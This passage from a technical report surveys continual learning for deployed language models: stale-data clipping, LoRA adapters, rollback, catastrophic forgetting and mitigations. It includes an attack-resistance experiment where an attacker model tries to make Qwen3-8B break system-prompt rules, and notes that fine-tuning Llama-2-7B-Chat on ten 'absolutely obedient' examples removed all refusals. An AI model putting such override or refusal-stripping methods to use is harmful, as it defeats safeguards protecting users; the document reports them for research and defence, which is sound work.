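For a good answer with A = 1, this expression stops growing once ρ reaches 1.2, so the example no longer contributes to the gradient. For a bad answer with A = −1, the same happens once ρ falls to 0.8. But if a bad answer has become much more probable since the server logged it, the minimum is the unclipped ρA, and its gradient can still be very large.

Clipping works well for moderately old data. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports experiments that trained a model of about one billion parameters on school maths problems, using each batch for 32 updates in a row. Two methods with clipped ratios scored 52% to 54%, about the same as training on fresh data. Ignoring the age of the data lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.5 points, and using the ratio without clipping lowered them by 4.6 to 6.3.

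Much older data is harder to use. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested data up to 1,024 updates old and found that the usual clipping range discarded most of the training signal. A range of 0 to 5 restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed, which the paper attributes to certain examples with negative advantages. *BAPO* (2025) reports that the model's outputs also lose variety faster as the data gets older, leaving it fewer alternatives to learn from.

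How long to keep examples is therefore a compromise. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning generally, a short window makes the estimates noisier, while a long one biases them towards older policies. Age here means the number of updates since collection, so a day-old conversation may be one update old in one system and fifty in another. Cursor has enough traffic to use almost entirely fresh data. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, a risk that a smaller company may have to accept.

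### Loading an adapter and keeping the old one

With LoRA, the server can keep the frozen weights in memory and change versions by swapping only the adapter. If the swap happens partway through an answer, the answer comes from neither version alone, and its logged probabilities mix the two. Wang and colleagues' system sends new weights to the server only at set boundaries, so that users always get a consistent version.

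A rollback means loading the previous adapter again. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a system that exports every update as an immutable adapter file linked to the data, settings and test results behind it. The link to the data matters because restoring old weights doesn't remove the cause of a fault. If a batch of incorrect rewards spoiled an update and stays in the stored data, the next round of training will use it again.

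Rollback helps only when someone notices a fault, which is one reason to test each candidate model before serving it, as Cursor does in its five-hour cycle.

### CLaaS, a complete loop on one task

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", combines these steps in one system. It stores each exchange in a buffer of up to 512 examples. A trainer on one GPU draws random batches of 32 from the buffer and updates a rank-32 LoRA adapter, while a server on another GPU keeps answering and loads each new version of the adapter as it arrives. The published algorithm does not test each version before serving it.

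Qwen3-8B received system prompts containing several rules, such as never revealing a codeword, while a second model tried to make it break one. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and received the result of each. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward. Before training, Qwen3-8B withstood 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt, but only 27.2% when it had three.

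The researchers gave the model 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and averaged the results of nine runs. "Forgetting" is the average drop from a group's best score to its final score, in percentage points.

| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not reported | not reported | 27.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
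| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Placing up to 20,000 tokens of earlier feedback in the prompt did slightly worse than doing nothing. The researchers say this is because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to follow every rule, and each scenario combines the rules differently.

Reusing data helped REINFORCE++ up to a point. Its final success rate was 31.2% when it could keep examples for 1 update, 35.8% for 5 and 43.9% for 25, but training collapsed at 50. SDPO kept improving over the same range, from 45.3% to 75.2%. Fallah and colleagues attribute SDPO's tolerance of older data to the slowly changing weights that supply its target. They found the best age limit for each method by trying values up to 100. A company can't do this with live users because it can't replay the same stream of conversations.

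The model had already trained on all five groups before the final test, so the 61.2% on unseen groups is a better estimate of how it would handle new scenarios. That is still more than twice the result with examples in the prompt. SDPO also received more information than the other training methods. After every failure, its feedback included an explanation that the message was an attack and that system instructions take priority. Much of the gain may come from learning that one general lesson, whereas real complaints vary far more.

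The experiment covers one task and one small model, and a program judges every answer. The forgetting score shows only that the model kept its resistance to earlier attacks. The researchers did not report tests of unrelated abilities, so the table would not show a decline in programming, for example.

### OpenClaw-RL and ordinary conversations

Wang and colleagues trained the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on conversations in which no program can check the answer. A judge reads the user's next message and scores the previous answer +1, −1 or 0. If the message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint, which the system uses much as SDPO uses feedback. Training combines the two because scores are available more often and hints contain more information.

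A language model played three users: a student who disliked bold text and numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. The researchers counted the sessions it took for the first reply to satisfy a user in three sessions in a row. When all three users shared a 4-billion-parameter model, training on both scores and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two systems that stored notes about the users without training the model needed 14.5 and 14.9.

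The feedback looks more like what a real assistant receives than the feedback in CLaaS does, but the goal is easier, because each preference would fit in a sentence of the prompt and the measure of success doesn't include whether the homework was right. The gain also required extra hardware, with six GPUs for training and judging in addition to the two that served the model.

### Continuing from last week or starting again

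For each new version, a company can continue training from the current model's weights or return to a fixed base model and train on old and new data together. Continuing takes less compute. If one batch of data arrives each week, a company that continues training processes 52 batches in a year. If it instead restarts every week with all the data collected so far, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 batches.

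*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared restarting the chat model each round with continuing from earlier weights, over four rounds. Each round involved collecting preferences between the latest model's answers, training a reward model on them and training the chat model against it. The main danger was over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers stop improving. Restarting was more robust, because models that continued from earlier weights often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds also helped greatly. However, the chat model had only 410 million parameters, and the preferences came from a larger reward model instead of human judges.

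When training continues from last week's weights, each version inherits what the previous one learned, including behavior from a faulty reward that engineers have since fixed. A KL penalty measured from last week's version limits each update, but fifty small updates in the same direction can still take the model far from where it began.

Restarting removes those habits from the weights but leaves them in the data. A wrong reward stays in the pool and affects every later version until someone deletes it. The pool also becomes outdated, because earlier versions wrote most of its answers and some may describe software that has since changed.

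In *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared continued training with starting again on changing code, without user feedback. Their models had to name the files relevant to a question about a software project. For questions about recent changes in the Flask project, a model freshly trained on the newer code found 57.8% of the right files, compared with 52.3% for one that continued from an older version. In Poetry, the fresh model scored 35% and the continued one 36%. In Pandas, putting summaries of the changes in the prompt scored 80% to 86% on new code, compared with at most 35% for continued training, but did worse on old code. Restarting therefore seems safer when the reward is unreliable, while for changes in facts neither kind of training may be the best method.

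### One shared adapter or many

A company can train one adapter on everyone's conversations or a separate one for each user. A shared adapter has more training data. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each simulated user, learning a preference took 15.0 sessions, about the same as with systems that only stored notes. The shared model took 10.3. It probably benefited from training on three users' sessions at once, and their preferences did not conflict.

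Conflicting preferences are a problem for a shared adapter. Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's taste after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and SDPO quickly undid what the model had learned. Two real users with opposite tastes would presumably keep undoing each other's training. Giving each user a separate adapter avoids this, and a company can roll one back without affecting anyone else. But the company can't run an A/B test on a single user, so it has much less evidence about whether each new adapter is an improvement.

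Storing a separate adapter for each user also takes a lot of space. A rank-16 adapter on 224 matrices of 4096 by 4096 has about 29 million numbers, or 59 megabytes at two bytes each. A million users would need 59 terabytes, and the server would have to fetch the right adapter for each request. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise in which users share one set of components and each has only a few coefficients for combining them. In a test on Mistral-7B, this nearly matched the performance of separate adapters while using up to 96 times less memory. Cursor is exploring another compromise, tailoring Composer to whole organisations or types of work.

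Having many adapters also makes the base model harder to replace, because each adapter adds a correction BA to a particular W and may not suit another W. *ReLoRA* (2026) speeds up retraining by using the change in the base model to initialize each new adapter, but the company still has to retrain and check every adapter it serves.

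## Why new training erases old abilities, and what low-rank adapters change

Every update changes weights that the model also uses for tasks this week's users didn't request. Many of the weights that help a model write Python also help it write Fortran, so a training step that improves its Python can worsen its Fortran. A short calculation gives the harm from a single step.

### How a step on one task changes another

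Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's error on a set of examples. Let L_A and L_B be the losses on tasks A and B, and let g_A and g_B be their gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest as the weights θ change. A step of size η down the gradient of B moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_B. If the step is small, the loss on A becomes

L_A(θ − ηg_B) ≈ L_A(θ) − η(g_A · g_B).

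The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, it is positive, and training on B also improves A. If they point in opposing directions, it is negative, and training on B makes A worse.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1). The dot product is −6 + 1 = −5, so a gradient step on B with η = 0.01 raises the loss on A by about 0.05. The same step lowers the loss on B by about 0.01 × (4 + 1) = 0.05. If the training data contain only B, the training loss falls and does not show the damage to A.

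A model that has fully learned A sits near the lowest point of L_A, where g_A is almost zero, so the first steps on B barely raise L_A. As the weights move away from that point, g_A grows, and each further step in the same direction raises L_A by more.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied a model trained on invented biographies. The model first learned to answer questions about 100,000 people and was then trained on 20,000 new ones. At the start of the second stage, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

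*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of memory to derive what makes two facts interfere. Each fact has a key k, a vector that represents its subject and the question about it. A training step on a new fact b moves the internal representation of an old fact a by an amount proportional to k_a · k_b. Questions phrased the same way ("The hometown of … is …") have similar keys even when they are about different people, so learning one answer shifts the others.

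The problem predates language models. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 as "catastrophic interference" in the small neural networks of the time. Palit and colleagues recount that other experiments from that period suggested the forgetting was partly an illusion, because training a network on unrelated associations could restore ones it seemed to have lost.

Forgetting also has causes other than opposing gradients. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing old data into training greatly reduces forgetting, but that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on how much remains.

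### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that stays hidden

A model that stops answering a question correctly may have lost the answer, or may still store it but no longer produce it. Zheng and colleagues tested this by retraining saved checkpoints for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then testing them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a checkpoint could succeed only if it had kept them. After 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy was about 10% before the retraining and close to 100% after it. At the end of the second stage, accuracy after retraining was still 96%. The model had kept nearly all the facts but had stopped using them to answer questions.

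The researchers call this spurious forgetting, and they report a second case that needed far less retraining. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful test request. After ten passes over ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Ten passes over ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the biographies, because ten refusals might teach a general habit of refusing.

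Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list, and then on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

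They explain the collapse as a shift that all the facts share. Early in training, the model learns that the new answers come from the second list, and this pushes every internal representation towards that list. The model then favours the second list over the first group's correct answers, although its representations still distinguish the first group's facts. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. The model eventually needs those parts to tell the new people apart, so training reduces the shift and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

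Recall of old facts also collapsed in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. It later recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their makers. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Much of the knowledge that seemed permanently lost was therefore still in the weights, at least in this one model.

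Continued fine-tuning can eventually erase hidden knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but could still interpret those rules when they appeared earlier in a sequence. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

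The two kinds of loss depend differently on the learning rate η, which scales each training step. Halving η doubled the time until the models stopped using the deleted rules, but quadrupled the time until they could no longer interpret them. Luo and colleagues attribute the first loss to a gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction, which moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. They attribute the second to random variation between batches, which moves the weights a distance proportional only to η√t because random steps partly cancel. If a company halves η and trains for twice as many steps, the consistent movement stays the same, while the random movement falls to (η/2)√(2t), about 71% of what it was.

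Luo and colleagues also trained an eight-layer model on English and French and then continued with English alone. Well before 100 steps, it stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately when they reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less well when they reintroduced it later. The 100-step figure is specific to this small model, and the researchers found a similar separation in two larger code models only in limited cases. The order still matters for a system that updates every few hours, because a little retraining will probably restore a missing skill if engineers notice the loss early, while a skill that users haven't needed through months of updates may have to be taught again.

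### Measuring forgetting over several updates

To measure forgetting, engineers keep a test for each task and run all the tests after every update. Let a(i, j) be the score on task j after update i, and let a(0, j) be the score before any update. Together these numbers form the score matrix. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, give the standard summaries for K updates, where update j trains on task j:

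- **Final average:** the mean of a(K, j) over all K tasks.
- **Backward transfer:** the mean of a(K, j) − a(j, j) over every task except the last. It is negative when later updates harm earlier tasks.
- **Forward transfer:** the mean of a(j−1, j) − a(0, j) over every task except the first. It measures how much earlier updates help with a task before the model trains on it.

Average forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed. Some work, including CLaaS, measures forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier score instead of from its score just after training. The two definitions give the same result in the example below.

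| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| After update 1 (trains on A) | **80** | 54 | 57 |
| After update 2 (trains on B) | 72 | **85** | 61 |
| After update 3 (trains on C) | 68 | 81 | **90** |

Task A's score has fallen 12 points, from 80 to 68, and task B's has fallen 4, from 85 to 81, so average forgetting is 8 points. An engineer who tests only the newest task sees a score of 90, the highest in the table, and misses these losses. The final average is (68 + 81 + 90)/3 = 79.7, compared with an average of 85 when each task was new. Forward transfer is ((54 − 50) + (61 − 55))/2 = 5 points, so the earlier updates helped a little with tasks the model had not yet been trained on.

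A model can show little forgetting because it remembers well or because it never learned much, so forgetting has to be reported alongside the final average score. The scores for individual tasks matter too, since an average loss of 8 can hide a loss of 12 on one task, or of 40 in a longer series. Live traffic isn't divided into tasks A, B and C, so a company has to choose the columns of its score matrix, such as programming languages or types of request, and the matrix cannot show a loss in an ability that has no column.

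### Why a frozen base does not protect old behaviour

A model trained with LoRA can still forget, even though its original weights stay unchanged, because every input also passes through the adapter. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds b(a · x) to the layer's output for an input x. This changes the output for every input that isn't perpendicular to a. Training fits a to the new examples without requiring it to be perpendicular to the old ones.

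A low-rank update can do more damage than a high-rank one, because the number of directions in an update matters less than their strength and where they point. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) shows this by splitting a weight change into directions, each with a strength σ and an input direction v. The squared change in the layer's outputs is the sum of σ²(v · x)² over all directions and all old inputs x. One direction of strength 10, along which an old input has a component of 0.5, contributes 100 × 0.25 = 25. A hundred directions of strength 1, along which the input has components of only 0.05, contribute a total of 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25.

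*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another in a transformer. In that model, whether forgetting occurs depends on the size of the adapter's change and the depth of the network.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

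A good experiment supports the idea that adapters protect old abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA with ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

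In "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", a model fully fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of Python code solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, compared with 22.4% for LoRA at rank 256. LoRA forgot less, scoring 61.7% on the three unrelated tests, compared with 54.5% for full fine-tuning. When the training data were questions and answers about programming, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less.

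The advantage almost disappeared in maths. After 16 passes over a set of maths questions, LoRA at rank 256 scored 56.7% on the unrelated tests and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%. Lower ranks generally forgot less but learned less. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for maths.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weight matrices. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest parts of the original matrix. LoRA often added strong new parts, called intruder dimensions, whose directions were unlike any in the original. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers found intruder dimensions at ranks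 up to at least 256, but none in a rank-2048 adapter trained on maths.

To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the maths task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength instead increased forgetting. The intruders therefore caused much of the forgetting but contributed little to the new skill.

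With the small language model RoBERTa and an adapter of rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task did not follow this pattern, so a company that tests only the new task could pick a harmful learning rate without noticing. Counting intruder dimensions requires no test data and could help the company choose between two candidate models that do equally well on the new task.

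Plain LoRA also led to heavy losses in other experiments. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a vision-language model learned to answer questions about one set of medical images, then trained on another set from a different medical field. Its performance on the first set dropped by more than 50%. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in performance outside the new task when nothing constrains the adapter.

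*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in LoRA's favour. Pandey trained BERT, an early language model, on four language tasks in a row and repeated the sequence five times. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA. Forgetting also dropped sharply in other set-ups when more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, which suggests that freezing helped more than low rank.

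However, the LoRA models finished with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%. With four tasks, the average accuracy just after training on each task equals the final average plus three quarters of the average forgetting, which gives about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. The LoRA models had little to forget because they had learned much less. Pandey used the same small learning rate for both methods, which may explain the gap, since adapters often need a larger one. When Pandey extended the LoRA sequence to six tasks, average forgetting stayed low compared with full fine-tuning, but accuracy fell sharply on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

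### Three small models and one long-lived adapter

A company that updates its model every week usually keeps training the same adapter. Paula and colleagues did this with three models of about a billion parameters each. They trained a single rank-8 adapter on 500 examples of classifying central bank statements, then on 500 school science questions, then on 500 arithmetic problems. They ran each sequence three times and averaged the results. The starting averages below are calculated from the changes they report.

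| Model | Average on the three tasks at the start | After three updates | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 32.0% | −19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 48.5% | −5.2 points |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38% | 59.1% | +3.0 points |

With the same data, rank and learning rate, Qwen improved on its earlier tasks, while Gemma ended up worse than before any training. So a company can't assume that settings safe for one base model will be safe for the next.

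Forgetting explains only part of Gemma's decline. All three models got 11 to 21 points worse at arithmetic when they trained on it. The training examples contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps that had helped them reach it. Task order also mattered. When the researchers reversed it, Gemma finished at 40.7%, about where it had started.

### How seven updates moved a larger model

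Wu followed a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, through seven updates. Its main network has 125 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them for each token. Each update taught the model to inflect words in another language, such as Northern Sami, Navajo or Armenian, from 5,000 examples. Wu compared three ways of storing what it learned. The first kept training one shared rank-16 adapter. The second trained a new rank-16 adapter for each language and merged it into the weights before the next update began. The third froze the main network and changed only an N-gram table, a large built-in memory where the model looks up numbers for each short run of tokens.

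After the seventh update, Wu compared the model's internal representations of ordinary maths and coding problems with those of the original model. Drift is the size of the change relative to the original representation.

| | Shared adapter | Merged adapters | N-gram table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on maths problems | 97% | 64% | 26% |
| Drift on coding problems | 39% | 35% | 15% |
| Maths problems solved, of 128 (71 before) | 32 | 94 | 68 |
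| Coding problems solved, of 64 (51 before) | 52 | 55 | 55 |
| Average change on the six earlier languages, in points | −11.7 | −7.0 | −7.3 |
| Final accuracy on all seven languages | 65.8% | 69.0% | 56.9% |

After training on word endings, the model with the shared adapter solved fewer than half as many maths problems as before. Much of the missing ability was probably hidden rather than erased, because responses without a readable final answer rose from 56 to 96. The model with merged adapters solved more problems than before, and its responses without a readable answer fell to 33. Large internal changes can therefore help or harm, and a drift of 64% doesn't mean that the model has lost 64% of its abilities.

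Drift on general problems also did not predict which languages the model forgot. Drift on a language's own test questions, measured from just after the model learned that language, tracked forgetting closely (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The N-gram table, for example, barely disturbed maths and code, but later languages overwrote entries that earlier ones also used. With the table, the model also learned the hardest languages poorly. In Northern Sami it answered 13 of 64 questions correctly, compared with 31 or 32 with the adapters. It lost none of those 13, which is another case of low forgetting after weak learning.

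Wu ran each method once, in one order of languages. In an earlier run on Llama-3-8B with somewhat different settings, forgetting was also greatest with the shared adapter and least with merged adapters.

### Merging adapters one after another

Merging means adding BA to W and storing the result as the new weight matrix. After t merged updates, the layer uses

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_tA_t.

An input x from the first task passes through every later adapter as well as its own. The second adapter's training loss covered only the second task's data, so nothing kept B₂A₂x small for inputs from the first task. The same is true of every adapter after it.

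How fast the unwanted changes add up depends on their directions. If each of 50 updates moves an old input's representation by one unit in the same direction, the total is 50 units. If the movements are all perpendicular to one another, the total is √50, or about 7, and if they oppose one another it is smaller still. In Wu's experiment, the changes from successive merges partly cancelled on maths problems, so the total squared drift was about 41% of what perpendicular movements would have produced. For the shared adapter it was 56%. This slowed the build-up of interference, but the drift was still large after seven updates.

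The sum of the adapters is also no longer low-rank. A year of weekly rank-16 adapters can add up to a change of rank 832. *ELLA*, by Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, points out that the combined update behaves like a full-rank change even though the original weights never trained. When the language model T5-Large was trained with plain LoRA on one task after another, it finished a standard benchmark with an average accuracy of 39.3%, compared with 28.5% for full fine-tuning. On a benchmark with a longer sequence of tasks, LoRA finished at 4.2% and full fine-tuning at 7.4%. Methods that constrain the adapters scored above 65% on both benchmarks, so the tasks were learnable.

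Shuttleworth and colleagues tested merging by training RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. At every rank they tried, the merged models lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned one, and forgetting was fastest at the lowest ranks. Weak learning doesn't explain this, because LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on the first task. Each task had left its own intruder dimensions in the merged weights. The researchers retrained the model's final classifier for each task before testing it, which would have recovered knowledge that only the old classifier had failed to use, so the loss lay deeper in the network.

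This result is compatible with Wu's finding that merging did better than a shared adapter, because the two studies compared merging with different alternatives. Training a shared adapter changes the same B and A for every new task, while merging keeps the old product and uses new matrices for the new task. Neither experiment suggests that a company can keep adding adapters indefinitely without harm.

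### What removing an adapter undoes

Removing an adapter that is still a separate file restores the original model. This reverses all the forgetting the adapter caused, whether it had hidden the old knowledge or disrupted the representations behind it, but it also removes the new skill. Paula and colleagues switched the adapter off to recover each checkpoint's base model and compare the two.

After a merge, engineers can restore the previous model from a saved copy. If they kept the latest adapter's B and A, they can instead subtract the product of the two, which restores the previous model apart from small rounding errors. Subtracting an adapter from the middle of the series creates a new model that needs its own tests, because the later adapters were trained with that adapter's contribution in place.

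Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore recommend keeping many adapters without combining them. This works when each request can be matched to one adapter, for instance because each customer has their own. It works less well for a company that makes a small update every week from all its users' interactions. A request may need what the model learned in both March and June, and loading only June's adapter leaves out what it learned in March.

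## Methods that reduce forgetting

A company that wants one model to use everything it has learned has to limit how much each new round of training disturbs earlier learning. Giving each update its own adapter isn't enough. The company can keep old examples in the training data, restrict which weights change, keep the outputs close to the previous version's, or use a training method that changes the model less.

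### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into each new batch. If a share r of the batch is old, training lowers

(1 − r) · L_new + r · L_old.

Replay protects old abilities but slows learning of new ones. In the earlier model with two weights, the gradient is (3, 1) for old task A and (−2, 1) for new task B. If a third of each batch comes from A, a step of size 0.01 leaves the loss on A unchanged and lowers the loss on B by about 0.017. Without replay, the same step size would raise the loss on A and lower the loss on B by 0.05.

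Pillai (2025), in *Replay to Remember*, tested replay by training a language model's LoRA adapter on a small batch of medical questions, then genetics, then law, and then going through the three fields again. A small buffer periodically returned earlier examples to the training data. GPT-4 rated the model's genetics answers at 4.3 out of 10 after the first batch, 3.2 after the fourth and 5.0 after the sixth. Pillai credits replay with the recovery, but the fifth batch was about genetics, which could explain it just as well, and there was no comparison run without replay. The perplexity figures also suggest a fault in the training or the measurement. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, and on genetics it rose from 2,907 to 326,263, which is worse than picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000.

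Better-controlled comparisons disagree about how much replay helps. *Sculpting subspaces* (2025), by researchers at the software company Red Hat, compared methods for training the language model T5-Large on 15 language tasks in a row. Plain LoRA finished with an average accuracy of 1.6% and replay with 54.2%. *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (Le and Venkatesh, 2026) trained six models on a sequence of question-answering tasks, and plain LoRA and replay both finished at 61.2% on average. Plain LoRA forgot much less in the second study, so replay had less room to improve on it. A replay buffer of fixed size also holds fewer examples from each past update as updates accumulate. If 1,000 examples are split evenly across 50 updates, each update gets only 20.

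*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes filling the buffer with the model's own outputs instead of the original answers. The company keeps the old prompts, runs the incumbent on them before each update and trains the candidate on the results. This reinforces what the model already does instead of pulling it towards someone else's wording, but it also reinforces the incumbent's mistakes unless a filter removes them. A company that isn't allowed to keep its users' prompts can write its own or have the model generate some, though these may miss what users ask.

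### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets unimportant weights move freely and penalises changes to important ones. Training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σₖ Fₖ (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)².

Here θ̃ₖ is the value of weight k before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old model's outputs are to that weight. To estimate it, a program runs the old model on old prompts and averages the squared gradient of each output token's log-probability. If F is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving the second by 1.

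*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives such a penalty from the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs. This divergence is zero before training and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. The first remaining term in its Taylor expansion is quadratic in the weight changes and, ignoring interactions between weights, equals ½ Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θ̃ₖ)². The penalty therefore approximates keeping the outputs fixed on old prompts, but less accurately as the weights move further from their old values.

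Elastic weight consolidation needs two extra numbers for every trained weight and an extra pass over the old data. The company can make this pass before it deletes the data, which is an advantage, but the results are modest. The method reached 45.1% in Red Hat's 15-task comparison, less than replay, and 61.7% in Le and Venkatesh's, half a point above plain LoRA.

Luo, Wang and colleagues get better results with a measure of importance that takes less compute. After each task, their method marks the weights that changed most and penalises the absolute size of any later change to them. This keeps most of the marked weights almost still, whereas a squared penalty allows many tiny changes. They used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on five visual reasoning tasks in a row. Final accuracy averaged 67.3% with their method, 57.4% with a squared penalty,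 56.2% when they protected random weights, and 55.9% with no protection. The method needs no old data. Its weaknesses are that it assumes the weights that changed most are the ones that matter, and that it protects more weights with every update, which leaves less capacity for learning.

### Keeping updates out of the directions that old tasks use

An update can also avoid directions that affect performance on earlier tasks. In the two-weight example, removing the part of B's gradient that lies along A's gradient leaves (−0.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to (3, 1). A small descent step using this remaining gradient leaves the loss on A unchanged and lowers the loss on B by 0.025, half as much as before.

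The difficulty is knowing which directions to avoid when the old data are gone. Red Hat's researchers infer them from the weights. They split each matrix W into its singular directions, treat the strongest as old knowledge, and change the gradient G to

G − U_h U_hᵀ G V_h V_hᵀ,

where the columns of V_h and U_h are the strongest input and output directions. Final accuracy on the 15 tasks was 71.3%. The researchers write that this leaves previous knowledge intact, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. It blocks only changes that connect a strong input direction to a strong output direction, so an old input along a strong direction can still produce something new along a weak one.

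O-LoRA, an earlier method, trains a new adapter for each task and pushes its directions to be perpendicular to those of all earlier adapters. It scored 69.6% in the same comparison. Its protection is also incomplete, because an old input usually has components outside the directions its own adapter used. The number of perpendicular adapters that fit in a layer is limited too. A layer with 4,096 input dimensions has space for 256 adapters of rank 16, which is enough for almost five years of weekly updates but less than two months of updates every five hours.

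Yang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SLoRA*, remove the harmful part of an adapter instead of constraining it. In a test with two tasks, they found that deleting the less important components of the second task's adapter improved performance on the first. Their method identifies noisy components by comparing the adapter's directions with those of the base model, and discards over 30% of the adapter's parameters. They report 29% less forgetting, which still leaves most of it in place, and up to 12% higher final accuracy, without using old data. The result fits Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that weakening intruder dimensions cut forgetting by a third.

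### Holding the outputs close to the previous version

Distillation works on behaviour directly. The candidate trains on new data and also on reproducing the incumbent's output probabilities, by minimising

L_new(θ) + λ · E[ KL( π_old(· | x), π_θ(· | x) ) ],

where E is an average over a chosen set of prompts x. The company has to run both models during training, and the candidate inherits the incumbent's faults along with its abilities. A company can also use this loss to contain an update, by choosing prompts in the format of its live requests.

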